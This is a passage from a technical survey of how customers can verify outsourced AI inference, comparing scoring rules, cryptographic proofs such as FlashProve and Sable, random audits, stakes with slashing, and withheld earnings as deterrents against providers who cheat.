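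The principal can also cheat by secretly choosing a test input that satisfies the formula, which would cut an honest worker's average payment from 0.8125 to 0.438. Azar and Micali assume that the principal follows the rule. Campanelli and Datta suggest enforcing it with a smart contract, but every message to a blockchain adds delay, so the worker would ideally send everything at once. This is usually done by replacing the principal's random questions with a hash, the shortcut that fails for random samples. Campanelli and Datta found that it also breaks both protocols they examined, Azar and Micali's from 2013 and Campanelli and Gennaro's from 2015. A worker could prepare an honest proof for one input and reuse it for another that differs only where the principal never looks. Hashing the whole input prevents this, but other attacks still earned nearly the full payment for a false answer.

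A cryptographic proof protects the principal regardless of the worker's motives, whereas a scoring rule offers almost no protection against a malicious worker, which can report a count that is off by one and lose only a millionth of the payment. But Campanelli and Datta estimate that producing a cryptographic proof typically takes at least a thousand times as much work as the computation itself, while a rational proof can add almost no work.

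Rational proofs also work when the principal reads only part of the input, even in some cases where ordinary proofs can't. For example, no ordinary proof can convince someone who reads only a few bits of a million-bit string that it contains an odd number of ones, because changing one unread bit would make the claim false. If the principal instead asks for the number of ones and pays by Brier's rule, the true answer earns the most even when the principal reads a single bit. However, a miscount of one costs only a trillionth of the maximum payment.

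### Neural networks

Campanelli and Datta use machine learning as an example of a job that a rational proof might cover, and report that Gensyn is exploring contracts that pay for a model's output. Gensyn's Verde system, described in the previous section, doesn't use a scoring rule.

The existing schemes fit large models poorly. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token, so checking one of them at random would catch a single false operation about once in 16 billion attempts. Checking each operation exactly would also require both sides to do the arithmetic in the same way.

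A scoring rule is easier to apply when the principal wants a total instead of a text. Suppose the principal wants to know what share of a million customer reviews a particular model would label as complaints. It could run the model on one random review and pay the worker by Brier's rule. But a worker that labelled only 10,000 reviews would skip 99% of the work and lose, on average, at most 1/40,000 of the maximum payment, so the principal would again be paying for an estimate.

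*The agent economy has a verification problem*, a blog post from the Arbitrum Foundation, describes a related check for Llama-2-7B that follows one path through the model instead of proving every step. The post claims this cuts the time from minutes to milliseconds. The method is closer to a random audit than to a scoring rule, because the client gives up certainty about any single answer and relies on a penalty for getting caught to deter cheating.

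## Cryptographic proofs of correct computation and what they cost

Unlike a payment rule, a cryptographic proof protects the principal even if the worker does not care about money. It lets the principal check a claim, such as "this model gives this answer to this question", with almost no chance of accepting a false one.

Such a proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest worker with a true claim always convinces the principal. Soundness means that any worker's chance of getting a false claim accepted is at most a tiny probability, called the soundness error. In audit terms, completeness makes the false-flag rate f zero, and soundness keeps the detection rate d very close to 1. The detection rates reported earlier depended on how the worker cheated, but the limit set by the soundness error applies to every method of cheating.

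Soundness protects the principal from malicious workers as well as rational ones, so the fee, the fine and the worker's wealth no longer matter. Most practical systems are sound only against workers that can't break a hash function. Cryptographers call these systems "arguments", though they are commonly called "proofs" too.

### Checking a matrix product

Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s how to check a matrix product without multiplying the matrices again. Suppose the principal sends a worker the matrices A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [5 6; 7 8], with semicolons separating the rows. The true product is [19 22; 43 50], but the worker returns C = [19 22; 43 51]. The principal picks a vector v of random zeros and ones, computes Bv, multiplies the result by A, and compares it with Cv:

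| v | A(Bv) | Cv | Error exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

If C is wrong, at least half of the possible vectors v expose the error. In that case, AB − C has a nonzero entry e in some row i and column j. Entry i of (AB − C)v equals e times vⱼ plus terms that don't involve vⱼ. Changing only vⱼ from 0 to 1 changes this total by e, so at most one of the two choices can make it zero and hide the error. One test therefore misses the error with probability at most 1/2, and k independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1/2ᵏ. Twenty tests bring this below one in a million. If the principal picks the entries of v from m different numbers instead of two, a single test misses with probability at most 1/m.

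Freivalds' test works because multiplying by a random vector combines each row of entries into one number. A product of two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns has about 17 million entries. If one entry is wrong, a principal who recomputes a single entry at random has a one in 17 million chance of finding the error. One run of Freivalds' test has at least an even chance. Multiplying the matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while one run of the test takes about 50 million.

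A language model's computation is mostly matrix products, but this test alone can't check a model's answer. The principal would need the weights and every intermediate matrix, and would still have to check the steps between the products.

### From one product to a whole computation

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan developed around 1990, extends the idea to very large sums. A worker claims that the values of a formula g add up to c over all combinations of 0s and 1s for its n variables. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, describes how each round removes one variable, until the principal only has to evaluate g once.

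Take g(x, y) = 2xy + 3x + y. Its four values are 0, 1, 3 and 6, so the true sum is 10. A worker that claims 11 might proceed like this:

1. The worker has to send the sum over y as a formula in x. The true formula is 8x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. The worker therefore sends something else, such as 9x + 1.
2. The principal confirms that 1 + 10 = 11 and picks a random value for x, say 5. The worker's formula gives 46, so the worker must now defend the claim that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 46. The true total is 41.
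3. The worker has to send g(5, y) as a formula in y. The true formula, 11y + 15, gives a total of 41, so the worker lies again and sends 16y + 15.
4. The principal confirms that 15 + 31 = 46 and picks a random value for y, say 7. The worker's formula gives 127. The principal computes g(5, 7), gets 92, and rejects the claim.

The worker escapes only if the principal picks a random number at which the worker's false formula agrees with the true one. Two different curves of degree μ meet at most μ times. For example, the lines 9x + 1 and 8x + 1 meet only at x = 0. If the principal picks from p numbers, the soundness error over n rounds is at most μn/p. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large prime to keep the numbers from growing, and use a large enough p to make this error negligible.

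The random numbers must be unpredictable, as *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) stresses. If the worker in the example knew that the principal would pick x = 0, it could send 9x + 1 and answer correctly from then on, and the principal would accept its false total of 11.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used sum-check in 2008 to prove the result of any computation arranged in layers. The worker first makes a claim about the top layer, which holds the answer. Each value there comes from values in the layer below, so the claim is about a large sum over that lower layer. Sum-check reduces it to a claim about one random combination of the lower layer's values. The principal repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the input, where it can compute the combination itself.

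Campanelli and Gennaro's payment scheme also works backwards through the layers, but the principal follows a single number at each step and may lose track of the error each time. A random combination includes every value in the layer, so an error almost never drops out of it. The small chances of losing the error at each layer add up, whereas in the payment scheme the chance of finding the error shrinks by a factor at each layer.

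### Turning the questions into one message

Gennaro, Gentry and Parno formally defined the principal's problem in *Non-Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2010). The client prepares a function once, then encodes each input, and the worker returns a result with a proof. A worker with realistic computing power must have only a negligible chance of getting a wrong result accepted, and encoding an input and checking its result must take the client less work than the computation itself. Their scheme relied on computing with encrypted data, which was far too slow for practical use.

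A succinct non-interactive proof, or SNARK, meets this definition with a single message that is much shorter than a record of the computation and that anyone can check at any later time. Designers turn the layered protocol into a SNARK by making two changes.

A cryptographic commitment spares the principal from reading the whole input, which for a language model includes billions of weights. The worker publishes a commitment to the weights and can later prove the value of any random combination of them, so the principal needs only the commitment. If the proof also reveals nothing about the weights, it is a zero-knowledge proof, or zkSNARK.

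They also replace the principal's random numbers with hashes of the worker's own messages. This shortcut failed for the random samples in "Seal, Then Sample", but is safe here because each fake has so little chance of passing. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ for a proof system for language models. A worker that tried a billion fakes a second for a century would have about a one in three trillion chance of success.

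### Why proofs of language models are slow

The worker has to do much more than run the model. Proofs deal with exact relations between whole numbers, and can't directly cover the rounded arithmetic that GPUs normally use. So designers replace the model with a version that computes in whole numbers and looks up the more complicated functions in tables. The worker then commits to the intermediate values and proves that each one follows from the others. Solberg counts about 600 billion intermediate values for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters.

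The prime modulus also makes large numbers wrap around. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 5 equals 1, so a worker could pass off 1 as the sum. Every step therefore needs extra checks that the true numbers are too small to wrap around.

Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM (2024) was one of the first systems to prove the output of large language models. It handled models with up to 13 billion parameters and took up to 15 minutes per proof. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative protocol that ran about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on Llama-2-7B but gives weaker guarantees. Other researchers made the proofs faster. FAR.AI's account of its *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) mentions a talk by Bing-Jyue Chen on how the gap between proving and running a model has narrowed over two years.

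### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which a team from Anthropic built with researchers from EPFL, MIT, StarkWare and elsewhere. With FlashProve, a model provider publishes a commitment to its weights and later proves that those weights produced a given output, without revealing them.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Maverick is a mixture of experts, so it uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token, and the proving work depends on that smaller number. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, a single Nvidia H100 GPU proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24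 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, notes that only one earlier system had proved Maverick's output, and it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes an average of nine seconds per 1,000 tokens, or 110 tokens per second. That speed depends on proving many requests together. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 111 tokens per second for a batch of 24 requests but only 17 for a single request.

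According to Anthropic's measurements, a proof takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. Estimates for cryptographic proofs in general are much higher. Campanelli and Datta estimated a factor of at least 1,000, and Arun and colleagues estimated at least 10,000.

Solberg points out that the FlashProve prototype checks only one token per proof by default, the most probable next token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't cover replies in which the model chooses tokens at random, as most commercial services do, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as complete. Radar Digital's *Anthropic presents FlashProve to verify AI models* (2026) adds that the 1,024-token limit is far below what commercial models accept, and that the provider can produce a proof only after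 answering.

FlashProve also proves the whole-number version of the model. On two sets of ordinary text, that version's most probable token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. An honest provider that served the 16-bit model could fail about that often when an auditor demanded a proof of one token. The rate may be lower on text the model wrote itself, where it tends to be more certain. To make f zero, the provider must serve its customers the whole-number version.

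A software mistake could also undermine the guarantee. The team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to establish that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote two programs that check proofs, a slow reference version in Lean and a fast one in C++. Both gave the same result on every test proof, but Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the C++ program match exactly. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

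Solberg's system, Sable, proves that a whole reply was computed correctly, including the random token choices and the point at which the model stopped, but it doesn't hide the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, 17 billion active | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
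| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 | 44 tokens per second for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |
| Reported overhead | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

### What the overhead is measured against

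The two overheads in the table have different baselines. Solberg compares proving with running the same whole-number model on Sable's own software. Anthropic compares proving with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, running Maverick in 8 bits on eight H100s. Against vLLM, the overhead was about 72 times across all runs and about 94 times when vLLM was busiest, because a busy server uses its GPUs more efficiently. Large providers keep their GPUs busy, so the higher figure is probably closer to the overhead they would see.

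*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes Anthropic's baseline more narrowly, as the time taken by prefill, the parallel pass in which a model reads its input before writing anything. This baseline suits a proof of one token after a long text, since vLLM also gets that token from a single pass. But for a customer who wants proof of a long reply, the better baseline is the time taken to generate the reply, which is a slower process. If generation has a third to a fifth of prefill's throughput, as Karvonen and colleagues estimate, the overhead for such a customer would be roughly 14 to 32 times.

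Song's main objection is that no commercial provider serves the whole-number version of a model, which is the version FlashProve proves. On long texts this version will eventually pick a different token from the original, and an honest provider running the original then has no valid proof. Providers can avoid this by switching to the whole-number version, but any resulting loss of speed or quality is then part of the overhead of proving. In Sable, the whole-number Qwen2.5-32B picked the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. It may still be nearly as useful, because the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on exams in general knowledge and arithmetic.

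Song proposes leaving the provider's normal software unchanged and proving only a random sample of each answer's computation, within a tolerance for rounding. Because a hash selects the sample, the provider could keep altering a fake computation until the sample misses the bad parts, so Song makes the sample large. If at least half of the computation is bad, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵, and a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than a 2⁻⁴⁰ chance of success. Without retries, about 40 checks would be enough.

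Under this design, a provider can skip just under half of the work on every answer and always pass. Lowering that limit from a half to a tenth takes 6.6 times as many checks. The method is also not fast yet. With a smaller sample and random numbers from an outside source, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU.

### Proving a random share of requests

A principal can reduce the cost by demanding proofs for only a random share of its requests. The proof then serves as the audit, and the audit cost γ is about 80 times the honest cost c if the principal pays for it. Suppose that the fee equals c and that the worker's best shortcut is to skip the job. The lowest audit rate that deters cheating is c/(c + F), so the principal spends γc/(c + F) per job on audits. To keep this at 1% of the fee, it needs a fine of

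F = 100γ − c.

With an honest cost of 400, the three kinds of audit compare as follows:

| Audit | Cost of one audit | Audit rate | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One parallel pass over the answer, at a quarter of c | 100 | 4% | 9,600 (24c) |
| Full re-execution | 400 | 1% | 39,600 (99c) |
| Cryptographic proof | 32,000 | 0.0125%, or one job in 8,000 | 3,199,600 (7,999c) |

If the fine is 600, the optimal contract using proofs would cost about 6,555 per job, compared with 560 for re-execution.

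A single request to a language model may cost only a cent, so a fine of 7,999 times the fee would be about $80, which any established provider can pay. For a fine-tuning job that costs $1,000, the fine would be about $8 million. Random proofs are therefore better suited to large numbers of cheap requests than to a few expensive jobs.

Rare audits also make it harder to fill a batch. At one proof per 8,000 requests, a provider needs 192,000 requests to collect 24 proofs. A large provider might receive that many in minutes, but a small one might have to prove each request alone. That would take about 6.4 times the GPU time per token and raise γ to around 500c.

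The contract must also specify who pays for the proof. If a proof costs the worker 32,000 and the fine for not providing one is only 1,000, even an honest worker will refuse to produce it. The principal can avoid this by paying for each valid proof on delivery. Otherwise the fine has to exceed the cost of the proof, as it does in the last row of the table.

### When a proof is worth the price

A principal that has the weights and a suitable machine should usually re-run the job rather than ask for a proof. By FlashProve's own figures, running Maverick over 1,024 tokens takes about 0.13 seconds of GPU time, while checking the proof takes 21 seconds on one processor thread. GPU time costs far more per second than processor time, so re-running the job and checking the proof may cost about the same. But the provider also spends more than nine seconds of GPU time producing the proof, which someone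 has to pay for.

A customer of a closed model doesn't have this choice. Guo and colleagues' method also keeps the weights secret, but each audit costs more and the customer has to trust a sealed-off processor. For the same 1% of spending, a principal could audit about one answer in 8,000 with proofs that cost 80c, but about one in 40,000 with Guo and colleagues' method. Their method does allow for rounding, so the provider can keep its normal software. Hardware attestation is cheaper than either for customers willing to trust the chip maker.

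Proofs are also useful when several parties need to be convinced and none trusts the others to re-run the job. Refereed delegation needs at least one honest worker with a copy of the model, whereas anyone can check a proof on an ordinary computer. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that a data centre is serving approved models.

A proof is most worthwhile when one answer matters much more than the rest. If a malicious worker wants to change a single decision, proving one request in 8,000 at random will almost certainly miss it, so the principal should demand a proof of that answer instead. Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, or nearly $16 per million tokens. That rate is about three times the highest input price in the *KBF* list, but the 6.4 cents is trivial if the answer decides a payment of $10,000. Since the provider can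 produce the proof afterwards, the customer can wait to see which answers matter.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that the committed weights produce a given output from a given input. It doesn't show that the output is true or that the model is good. For example, if the model makes a wrong diagnosis, an honest provider can still prove that the diagnosis came from that model.

A commitment to secret weights also doesn't show which model they belong to. With an open model, anyone can compute the commitment from the published weights and compare it with the provider's. The owner of a closed model could commit to a weak model, give it a better model's name, and still give a valid proof for every answer. An independent evaluator can limit this by testing the model behind the commitment and publishing the results. Customers can then use proofs to confirm that the provider is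 still serving the tested model.

Many providers add hidden instructions to a customer's question, and these can change the answer as much as a different model would. FlashProve-Next has the provider commit to its hidden instructions along with the weights, so the provider can't change them unnoticed, but the customer still doesn't learn what they are.

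## Deposits, withheld earnings and repeated dealing

A fine deters a worker only if the principal can collect it. The principal can make a company under contract pay, but suing an anonymous GPU owner in another country over a job worth a few cents is impractical. When the worker is a stranger, the principal has to hold the money in advance or offer future income that the worker would lose if caught cheating.

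The most direct method is a stake, a deposit that the worker loses some or all of when caught cheating. *Mechanisms for Outsourcing Computation via a Decentralized Market* (Eisele, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2020) describes a market for idle computers in which both the buyer and the worker place a deposit before each job. The buyer re-runs a random subset of jobs. If it disputes a result, a mediator that both sides accepted in advance re-runs the job, and the loser's deposit pays the mediator and compensates the other side. The buyer needs a deposit because it can cheat too, by sending a job whose result changes from run to run and then rejecting the worker's answer. The mediator therefore runs a disputed job several times and rules against the buyer if those runs give different results.

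AI networks more often take one standing stake that covers all of a worker's jobs. EigenAI's workers place theirs with EigenLayer, which lets deposits that already secure the Ethereum blockchain also guarantee other services. EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* explains that each service sets its own conditions for slashing (taking some or all of the stake). EigenAI's design, by Alves and colleagues, gives part of the slashed stake to whoever challenged the result and part to the verifiers who re-ran the job.

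Let S be the stake and α the share of it that a caught worker loses. If the worker receives its fee on delivery and keeps it even when caught, and audits never miss, cheating on one job doesn't pay when

λαS ≥ g.

This is the deterrence condition with αS in place of r + F. Suppose that serving a quantized model saves the worker 100 on a job with a fee of 400, that the principal audits 1% of jobs, and that a caught worker loses 20% of its stake. The stake must then be at least 50,000, which is 125 times the fee.

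S should include only money that the worker itself would lose. Many networks let other people add their coins to a worker's stake, and Sigma Prime's *eigenlayer slashing edge case* describes how slashing an EigenLayer worker reduces what these backers can withdraw. A worker that owns a tenth of its stake bears only a tenth of the penalty directly. Inference.net's *network security* page states that only the worker's own stake is at risk on its test network. If the price of the staked coin halves, the principal has to audit twice as often to keep the same deterrence.

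### Why a shrinking stake can reward constant cheating

*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that the one-job test can fail when the same stake covers many jobs. In the example above, a worker that cheats in every round is caught about once every 100 rounds and saves 10,000 in that time. The first penalty is 20% of its 50,000 stake, also 10,000, so it breaks even. The second is 20% of the remaining 40,000, or 8,000, and the third is 6,400. The worker still saves 10,000 between penalties, so it comes out ahead from the second one on.

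To correct the test, let δ be the chance that the relationship survives another round. (Shang and colleagues also fold in the small cost of tying up capital.) A worker that always cheats can expect to save

g + δg + δ²g + … = g/(1 − δ).

Its expected stake shrinks by a factor of 1 − λα each round, so its expected penalties add up to

λαS/(1 − δ(1 − λα)).

Constant cheating doesn't pay when the penalties are at least as large as the savings, which requires

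λαS ≥ g(1 + δλα/(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.95, λ = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the factor in brackets is 1.038, so the stake has to be 51,900 instead of 50,000. Dividing both sides by λα makes the reason clearer:

S ≥ g/(λα) + gδ/(1 − δ).

The first term is the one-job test. The second is what the worker expects to save in later rounds, here 19 times 100. The slashes can't total more than the stake, so if the stake is smaller than those savings, no audit rate can deter constant cheating.

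The size of the correction depends on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues use one day because pay and penalties settle daily. Suppose instead that the worker does 1,000 jobs a day, each with its own 1% chance of an audit and its own 20% slash, and still has a 95% chance of lasting another day. The worker can then expect to do about 19,500 more jobs, and the stake must be about 2 million, 40 times what the one-job test requires.

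Shang and colleagues calculate that constant cheating would raise a worker's income by 1.5% to 8% on three networks, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn. These figures assume a stake that only just passes the one-job test, and even then they look too high for EigenAI. With λ = 0.01, α = 0.2 and δ = 0.95, their formula gives 0.9% if cheating saves 25% of the fee and 1.5% if it saves 40%, the largest saving in their range. They also report stakes of 1,000 to 10,000 fees, well above the roughly 130 that the corrected condition requires in the daily example. With 1,000 separately penalised jobs a day, it would require about 5,000, which is more than some of those stakes. The one-job test is flawed, but there is only weak evidence that these networks currently reward constant cheating.

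However, they use a δ of 0.92 to 0.98, although their estimate that between 0.5% and 1.5% of workers leave each day implies a δ of about 0.985 to 0.995. Those higher values raise the factor from 1.038 to between 1.13 and 1.4.

### Closing the gap

Taking the whole stake solves the problem because a caught worker has nothing left and drops out, so it can never cheat under a reduced stake. The condition λS ≥ g is then enough. However, a false flag also takes an honest worker's whole stake. At VeriLLM's false-flag rate of 1.9%, an honest worker that does 1,000 jobs a day and faces a 1% audit rate would lose its stake about every five days.

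After taking part of the stake, a principal can also dismiss the worker or make it restore the full stake before it continues. Every catch then costs the worker the full αS, and the one-job test works again. Ethereum does something similar with the validators that maintain its ledger. Under the rules described in eth2book's *Part 2*, an offender immediately loses one sixty-fourth of its balance and joins the queue to leave. Dismissing a worker only when its stake falls below some minimum is a much weaker deterrent. If the minimum is 10% of the original stake and each catch takes 20% of what remains, the worker isn't dismissed until the eleventh catch.

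Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate repair with three parts:

- **Audits that follow suspicion.** The network scores each worker on how its answers compare with a reference sample and with other workers' answers, and on unusual response times and lengths. With their suggested settings, the audit rate is 1% at a score of zero and 6% at a score of 0.1.
- **Slashing that follows reputation.** A caught worker loses between 20% and 50% of its stake, depending on how likely its record makes it that it is a cheat.
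- **A slow exit.** The stake of a departing worker stays locked for 200 rounds, and the part that the network can slash shrinks steadily over that time.

The first part works only if the score detects cheating. Shang and colleagues measured the score on nine pairs of Qwen2.5 models, each pairing a contracted model with a cheaper substitute. Occasional cheating raised the score more than in proportion to its frequency. When a 4-bit copy replaced 10% of a small model's answers, the fitted signal was about 15% as strong as when it replaced all of them.

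They then simulated the repair with a baseline audit rate of 20%, a cheating gain of a quarter of the fee and a stake of about three fees. The table gives the change in a worker's income from cheating:

| Design | Cheating at the best steady rate | Cheating, then leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the stake per catch | +13.6% | +13.5% |
| 50% of the stake per catch | +9.4% | +11.8% |
| Repair, slashing from 10% | +6.2% | +9.3% |
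| Repair, slashing from 30% | 0% | −8.8% |
| Whole stake | −84% to −87% | −84% to −87% |

The paper's headline result, that the repair cuts the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%, compares the third row with the first. Compared with the second row, the cut is 21% to 34%. Cheating becomes unprofitable only when the repair starts from a higher slashing share.

The proof covers workers that cheat at a steady rate above a chosen minimum, 10% in the suggested settings. It is an open question whether it extends to workers that vary how often they cheat, and a substitute model that left no trace in the score would defeat the first part. The repair also lowers the necessary stake only slightly in ordinary conditions, from 130 fees to 120 with EigenAI-like settings and δ = 0.95. A principal that can dismiss a caught worker probably doesn't need the repair.

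### Unpaid earnings as the fine

A stake excludes anyone who can't afford one. Lin and Zhang propose a market in which the owner of a single GPU can join with almost no capital, because the worker's own unpaid earnings serve as the deposit. (Lin works for Yunyong Century, an AI company in Beijing.) Each payment waits for W days before the worker receives it. A worker caught cheating loses all of its pending earnings E and any bond B that it posted on joining. Cheating on one job therefore costs it λd(B + E) on average, and doesn't pay if

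λd(B + E) ≥ g.

If the only pending payment is the fee for the current job, E equals r, and this is the ordinary deterrence condition with the bond as the fine. But a steady worker that does n jobs a day has nrW pending. Without a bond, the audit rate has to be at least g/(dnrW), and multiplying by n gives the number of audits per day:

g/(rdW).

The number of jobs has dropped out. A worker that does ten times as many jobs has ten times as many chances to cheat, but it also has ten times as much to lose on each. Lin and Zhang set g equal to r, d to 0.9 and W to seven days, which gives 0.16 audits a day. They double this for safety, to 0.32, or about one audit every three days. With a fee of 400:

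| Jobs per day | Pending earnings | Audit rate | Audits per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 560,000 | 1 in 630 | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 5.6 million | 1 in 6,300 | 0.32 |
| 20,000 | 56 million | 1 in 63,000 | 0.32 |

If an audit costs 200, auditing the middle worker costs an average of about 0.03 per job, compared with 80 in the running example, where the principal audits 40% of jobs.

Setting g equal to r is cautious. Lin and Zhang cite the published prices of BeeNet, a live network that they present as an early example of their idea, though they could not verify how it works internally. BeeNet pays GPU owners $0.056 per million tokens, and Lin and Zhang estimate that the electricity costs $0.019 for a card that produces 400 tokens per second. A worker that skipped the job would therefore save about a third of its fee in electricity. If that were its only gain, 0.11 audits a day would be enough,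 but it could also sell the free time on its GPU, which could bring g close to r.

Audits this rare deter cheating but catch little of it. A worker that cheats on all of its 2,000 daily jobs is caught after three and a half days on average, by which time it has delivered about 7,000 wrong results. A malicious worker that corrupts one job has a 1 in 7,000 chance of being caught.

Gonka, a working network of GPU owners that sells AI inference, also withholds pay. Gonka's *Architecture* explains that the customer gets each answer immediately and other workers validate it afterwards, so withholding payment doesn't delay the answer. According to Gonka's *Rewards*, a worker with too many invalid results loses its pay for the whole epoch (about a day). The network also removes it from the active list and slashes its stake, by 20% under the defaults in Gonka (2025).

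Gonka's stake alone would be a weak deterrent for a busy worker, because Gonka's *Collateral* limits slashing for invalid results to once per epoch. After that, more wrong answers in the same epoch would not increase the slashing penalty. Losing the day's pay adds a penalty that does grow with the number of jobs.

As of March 2026, Gonka released all pay evenly over about 180 days, so a steady worker had roughly 90 days' earnings waiting. The documentation lists only the current epoch's pay and the stake among the penalties for invalid results. If these unreleased earnings were also at risk, Gonka could deter the same cheating with about a ninetieth of the audits it would need with only one day's pay at risk.

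### How many false flags honest workers can bear

Large forfeits make false flags expensive, and auditing less often doesn't help. To deter a cheat, its average loss per job, λdE, has to be at least g. An honest worker loses λfE on average, which is f/d times as much, so its loss is at least gf/d. If it will accept losing at most a share ε of its fee, the scheme can work only when

f/d ≤ εr/g.

The audit rate, the number of jobs and the length of the wait cancel, so the limit on f is the same for a network of any size. With ε = 1%, g = r and d = 0.9, f has to stay below 0.9%. At that limit, an honest worker loses a week's pay about once in 700 days. Lin and Zhang's safety factor doubles the audits, which also doubles the honest worker's losses, so f has to be below 0.45% to keep those losses at 1%.

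The same ratio applies to any fine, including a stake. Some of the tests described earlier pass only if the gain from cheating is well below the fee:

| Test | f/d | Honest worker's minimum loss if g = r | If g = r/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriLLM | 1.9% | 1.9% of its fees | 0.5% |
| Token-DiFR, 4-bit weights, 300 tokens | up to 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| IMMACULATE, hardest 8-bit case, estimated f of 0.001% | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
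| The same, if f is really 0.1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

IMMACULATE could support an open market despite its low detection rate, as long as its false-flag rate is as low as its designers estimate, because avoiding even a few false flags can matter more than a higher detection rate.

This ratio is a limit at a given price, although Lin and Zhang call it the condition for the whole mechanism to work. The principal can raise the fees it pays to cover the average loss, but small owners may still leave because they lose a whole week's pay at once. Appeals help, and so does letting the auditor abstain when a mismatch is ambiguous, as long as this benefits honest workers more than cheats.

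### New identities

Dismissal costs a worker its future profits, so it can serve as a fine even without a stake or withheld pay. Suppose the principal pays 420 for jobs that cost 400, and the worker does 1,000 jobs a day and has a 95% chance of keeping the work from one day to the next. The worker makes 20,000 a day, and its expected future profit is 19 times that, or 380,000. If the principal dismisses a cheat immediately, auditing about 0.1% of jobs is enough to deter the worker from cheating to save 400 on a job. The extra 20 per job is much less than the 80 the principal would otherwise spend on audits.

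The threat of dismissal fails if the worker can return under another name. Creating an account on an open network takes almost no money or effort, so a dismissed worker has to lose something that is hard to replace. A stake meets this requirement because a new account needs a new deposit.

Withheld earnings start at zero, so Lin and Zhang audit new workers heavily and audit them less as their earnings build up. On its jth job, a new worker has j fees pending. With Lin and Zhang's safety factor, the audit rate is 100% for the first two jobs, about 71% for the third and 22% for the tenth. The first job also requires a small bond, B. If the principal always audits that job and catches 90% of cheats, then 0.9(B + r) must be at least g. When g equals r, B must be at least 0.11 of a fee, or about 44 for a fee of 400.

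The scheme suits steady workers better than occasional ones. A newcomer goes through 16 to 26 audits before its pending earnings reach their normal level, depending on whether it does 200 or 20,000 jobs a day. That is a small burden for a worker that stays for months, but a worker that does 20 jobs and leaves will face six or seven audits, about a third of its work.

Abandoned accounts don't cost the principal much if it audits by re-execution, because the audit also produces the right answer. Splitting work between accounts is a bigger problem, because ten accounts that do 200 jobs each need ten times as many audits as one account that does 2,000. The owner doesn't gain from splitting the work, since each account still faces the full deterrent, but the principal's costs go up. The principal could charge each account for its own audits.

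Shang and colleagues' repair also has to handle workers that discard a bad reputation. They give a condition on the initial level of suspicion a network should assign to newcomers. Their theorem requires this level to be above a threshold, but their proof implies that it should be below that threshold. The condition needs correcting before a network uses it.

### Slow verdicts, early pay and exit

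A worker can continue to cheat while it waits for a verdict. In Lin and Zhang's example, a worker that always cheats does so for three and a half days, on average, before the principal selects a job whose audit exposes it. If the verdict takes another T days, and cheating saves the whole fee, the worker saves 3.5 + T days' pay and then loses seven days' pay. Cheating becomes profitable once verdicts take longer than three and a half days. The safety factor of 2 is therefore needed if audits are slow or appeals are common.

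Workers would prefer a shorter wait for their money. Cutting it from seven days to one raises the number of audits needed from 0.32 a day to 2.2. That hardly matters for a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day, but for one who does ten, it means checking 22% of the work. Small owners, who are the most likely to need quick payment, would therefore have the largest share of their work checked. A worker with savings can avoid the wait by posting a bond equal to the earnings that the principal would otherwise withhold.

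A worker that plans to quit creates a similar problem, because it can cheat on its last jobs and hope to collect its money before an audit finds the cheating. If it stops work and the verdict takes three days, the principal can take only four of the seven days' earnings. The principal can prevent this by freezing all of a worker's pending pay as soon as it selects one of that worker's jobs for an audit.

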